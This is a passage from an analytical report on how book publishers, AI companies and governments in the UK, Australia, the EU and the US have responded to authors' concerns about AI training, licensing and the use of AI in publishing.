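A licence could cover a modest loss of income for an author with several books. Four novels licensed on HarperCollins' terms would bring $3,333 a year, enough to replace a third of a $10,000 income from books. The fee for one novel would replace only about 8 percent of it.

First-time novelists would get nothing from training licences because they have no books to license, although competition from AI may hurt them most. Freelance copywriters are also unlikely to benefit. The evidence that AI has reduced income is strongest for them, but their clients often own the text they write, and much of it never appears in a book. A tax or grant could reach both groups, as one of Gero and colleagues' interviewees suggested.

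Losing readers can also reduce an author's future income, and a fee for old books does not prevent that. Publishers look at past sales when deciding what to offer for the next book, so a novelist whose sales fall may get a smaller advance or no contract.

### How the five publishers answered

When the open letter came out, NPR asked the five publishers named in *Against AI* for a response, and only Simon & Schuster replied before the deadline. The company said it took the concerns seriously and was "actively engaged in protecting the intellectual property rights of our authors". This reply addressed a complaint about AI companies, although the signatories had asked what Simon & Schuster itself would do.

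Foster writes in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI* that none of the five publishers has publicly banned its authors from using AI. Some have made narrower promises, in several cases before the letter appeared.

| Publisher | Closest promise | What it has done or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin Random House | Its UK company says people will shape every book | Synthetic narrators for a small number of audiobooks |
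| HarperCollins | Authors had to opt in to its training deal | Tests of AI-assisted translation at Harlequin in France |
| Simon & Schuster | To protect authors' intellectual property | A trial of the workplace software Skan AI |
| Hachette | To avoid "creative" uses of AI, or get rightsholders' consent | "Operational" uses, including short marketing texts |
| Macmillan | Its UK company, Pan Macmillan, will label "significantly AI-generated" content | AI tools that help its UK staff produce text, images and audio |

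Hachette Book Group's policy, set out in its *Author AI FAQ* (2025), is the most detailed. Submitted work must be original to the author and not generated by AI. Authors may use AI to brainstorm characters, find titles or do research without telling anyone, but must summarise other uses for their editor, a duty Hachette was adding to its contracts. The company also promises not to license a book for training a language model without the author's consent.

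Hachette calls a use of AI "creative" if it replaces the creative work of an author, designer, illustrator or translator. It will avoid such uses or "at the very least" get consent from the relevant rightsholders. Under that exception, a novelist who owns the translation rights could agree to an AI translation, and the translator who would have had the job would have no say. The definition leaves out narrators and editors. Hachette's list of acceptable operational uses includes checking spelling, syntax and grammar, which overlaps with what copy-editors and proofreaders do.

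*On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (RealClearBooks, April 2026) reported that Hachette had been negotiating with Alighieria, which makes AI editing software. Alighieria's co-founder confirmed that the companies were in contact but would not give details. Hachette had cancelled Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* in March 2026, citing its AI policy, according to *Recent Publishing Controversy Highlights Companies' Need for AI Use Policies* (Post, 2026).

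Penguin Random House has been firmer about training than about its own use of AI. It told its authors that it adds a notice to its copyright pages forbidding anyone to train AI on the book. Researchers call such notices *AI refusal statements*. According to *Don’t train your model on my novel*, they probably have no legal force, but they show what authors want and could support collective action. In Britain, Penguin (2024) promised that "highly talented humans" would shape every book "from beginning to end". A publisher could keep that promise while using AI for much of the work, as long as people supervised it.

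The company has also declined to rule out AI narration. Amanda D'Acierno, the global president of its audio division, said in November 2024 that it would be "almost negligent" not to experiment with AI, The Bookseller reported. One suggested use was audiobooks about AI, where a synthetic voice suits the subject. That would take little work from narrators, but the policy does not prevent the company from using AI narration more widely.

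Pan Macmillan says human authorship should be the "default setting, not a specialist label", so it will label any AI-generated books it publishes. Readers could then avoid them. But the signatories of *Against AI* asked publishers not to release such books at all, and Pan Macmillan's policy does not rule them out.

Publishers are adopting AI quickly. In a British survey by Miriam Johnson of Oxford Brookes University and the Independent Publishers Guild, 76 percent of publishing professionals used it, up from 42 percent in 2023, according to Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*. Entangled Text's *Big Five publishers use AI tools quietly while fighting* (2026) summarised what staff at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette told WIRED about AI's use for tasks including emails to agents, publicity copy and cover art. Agents suspected editors of using AI to write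 rejection letters.

Publishers are also fighting AI companies in court. In May 2026, Hachette and Macmillan joined the novelist Scott Turow in suing Meta and Mark Zuckerberg (complaint reproduced in Currier, 2026). In Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026), the critic Maris Kreizman sees a contradiction between such lawsuits and publishers' embrace of AI. Macmillan's lawyers once made Kreizman get permission for every television image in a humorous book, at a cost of about $50,000, but Kreizman thinks publishing executives have now largely given up resisting AI.

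The publishers' behaviour is consistent with their commercial interests. Unlicensed training costs them licence fees, while AI tools cut their costs. They are therefore reliable allies on copyright but much less so on jobs. They can also disagree with authors about who gets the money from a win. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up their claims on long-out-of-print books in Anthropic's settlement, and to compensate authors whose books they had failed to register.

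### Which promises authors can enforce

An author can enforce a publisher's promise if it is in her contract. If her contract barred Hachette from licensing her novel for AI training and Hachette did so anyway, she could sue for damages. A statement on a website gives her much less protection, because the publisher can usually change it without asking her. Hachette describes its FAQ as a reference for authors and expects parts of it to change.

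Contracts currently restrict authors' use of AI more tightly than publishers'. A publisher can cancel a book over undisclosed AI text, but an author who suspects her publisher used AI on the cover has to find out what the company did and then find a contract clause that forbids it.

Copyright is a poor substitute for such a clause. The artist Robert Santora sued Hachette over new covers for Sandra Brown's novels, alleging that it had used techniques such as AI to adapt his work. Hachette said its own designers had made the covers. The judge dismissed the case because Santora had not shown that they were similar enough to his, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). If the covers had looked nothing like Santora's, he would have had no copyright claim even if AI had made all of them.

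Staff, translators and narrators are usually not parties to the contract between author and publisher. They need their own agreements, as American screenwriters have through their union, or authors willing to insist on clauses that protect them. The University of Michigan Press says in its *Artificial Intelligence* policy that it will use AI to "augment human labor rather than replace it". This is close to the pledge on staff in *Against AI*, but an employee would still need a contract or a union to enforce it.

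Readers have some power to enforce public promises. Pan Macmillan would risk bad publicity, and perhaps action under consumer law, if it sold an AI-written novel as human work. But it has not defined "significantly", so the publisher and a reader could disagree about whether a novel that was one-fifth AI text broke the promise.

### What AI companies have offered

AI companies have mainly offered ways to opt out. OpenAI and Google let website owners tell their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to gather text for training. This opt-out does not cover copies of a novel on other sites. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say which works they owned and whether the company could train on them. OpenAI planned to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date.

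Licences, publishers' promises and government policy have offered authors little protection against imitation. Hachette told its authors in March 2025 that it knew of no accepted technical measure that could stop people from generating stories in their style. In a blind test with 50 authors, the models imitated living writers when asked. Grammarly withdrew Expert Review only after public criticism, and that complaint was about the use of names, not style.

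Licensed companies have made firmer promises. The company that bought a licence from HarperCollins must limit word-for-word copying, and authors on the marketplace Created by Humans can forbid quotations or summaries. Created by Humans can end a licence if the buyer breaks the terms, but it will not sue on an author's behalf. None of these restrictions protects an author's style, so an AI company could obey them all and still sell a model that writes convincing thrillers in that style.

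Some AI services use whole books with publishers' agreement. Google lets readers ask questions about ebooks they have bought, and the feature covers more than 100,000 titles from publishers including Penguin Random House and Macmillan, according to Android Authority. Rasenberger called the partnership "a positive step forward". Readers must buy a book to use the feature, so authors can earn royalties, but a reader might ask for a summary and skip the next book in the series.

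### Britain and Australia

The British government's consultation on its proposed opt-out exception received 11,520 responses, according to the European Writers' Council's *UK* (2026). In 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to add a duty of disclosure to a data bill. The government rejected the duty but agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI.

In March 2026, shortly before the government's report was due, a Lords committee recommended that companies should have to obtain licences. The Australian Society of Authors reported that the committee also urged ministers to rule out an opt-out exception publicly, as Australia had. In its report, the government then moved away from the exception. Pan Macmillan welcomed the decision as a "positive step forward".

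Britain therefore still has its old law, which makes no exception for commercial training. Writers are better off than they would have been under the proposal, but Getty's failed case against Stability AI showed that the law helps them little when a company trains its model abroad.

Nina George of the European Writers' Council said Britain had backed copyright but "not necessarily" authors. The government set up four working groups, which left the main questions about disclosure and enforcement open. The council wants penalties for past use, a list of every title used by each model operating in Britain, and a market ban on companies that refuse. In September 2026 the Writers' Guild of Great Britain was still collecting signatures for compulsory disclosure, and its president, the playwright Jack Thorne, called on the new prime minister to act urgently.

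Australia's debate followed a similar course. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of a copyright exception for text and data mining. Writers' and musicians' organisations objected, and in October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. In 2026 ministers considered payment schemes, and the same organisations had to campaign again.

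### The European Union and the United States

The EU has gone further on disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

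The summary names large datasets and the main websites a company collected text from, but it does not have to list individual books. If a company reports using a collection of 200,000 books, a novelist may be able to find her title in it, but she learns almost nothing if the company reports only "commercially licensed books". The European Writers' Council says the opt-out "has not worked" in Europe for years or that companies ignore it.

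The act also requires labels on AI-generated text, but only if the text is meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. An AI-written romance would therefore not usually need a label.

The US government has moved closer to the AI companies' position. In 2025 the Association of American Publishers urged the White House to reject "sweeping exceptions to copyright" and condemn the use of pirate sites, Publishers Weekly reported. But that July, President Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book and article their models learned from. The Department of Justice later filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI in the authors' most important case, though it does not bind Judge Stein.

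### What would have happened without the letters

The campaigners can't claim credit for every change, because some came before their letters. Hachette first wrote its AI policy in November 2023 and published the current version in March 2025, three months before *Against AI*. Penguin Random House had also added its copyright notices before that letter. The Guild's 2023 letter may have influenced both companies, but they also wanted to protect rights they owned. The European Parliament voted for a summary of copyrighted training data in June 2023, a month before the Guild released its letter.

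Other gains came more from lawsuits and contracts. Anthropic settled because it faced a trial and enormous damages. HarperCollins had a practical reason to ask its authors first, since most of them probably still held the rights. Britain has had collective licensing for more than 40 years, so the Copyright Licensing Agency would probably have developed an AI licence anyway, though the ALCS survey may have encouraged it to do so.

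Britain is where the campaigns most plausibly changed the outcome. The government had named the opt-out exception as its preferred policy and the companies wanted it, but ministers dropped it after more than a year of organised opposition. Australia is a similar but slightly weaker case, because the exception there was only an advisory body's suggestion. In both countries writers campaigned alongside musicians, publishers and news companies with much larger lobbying budgets, so it is impossible to say how much the writers' own letters contributed.
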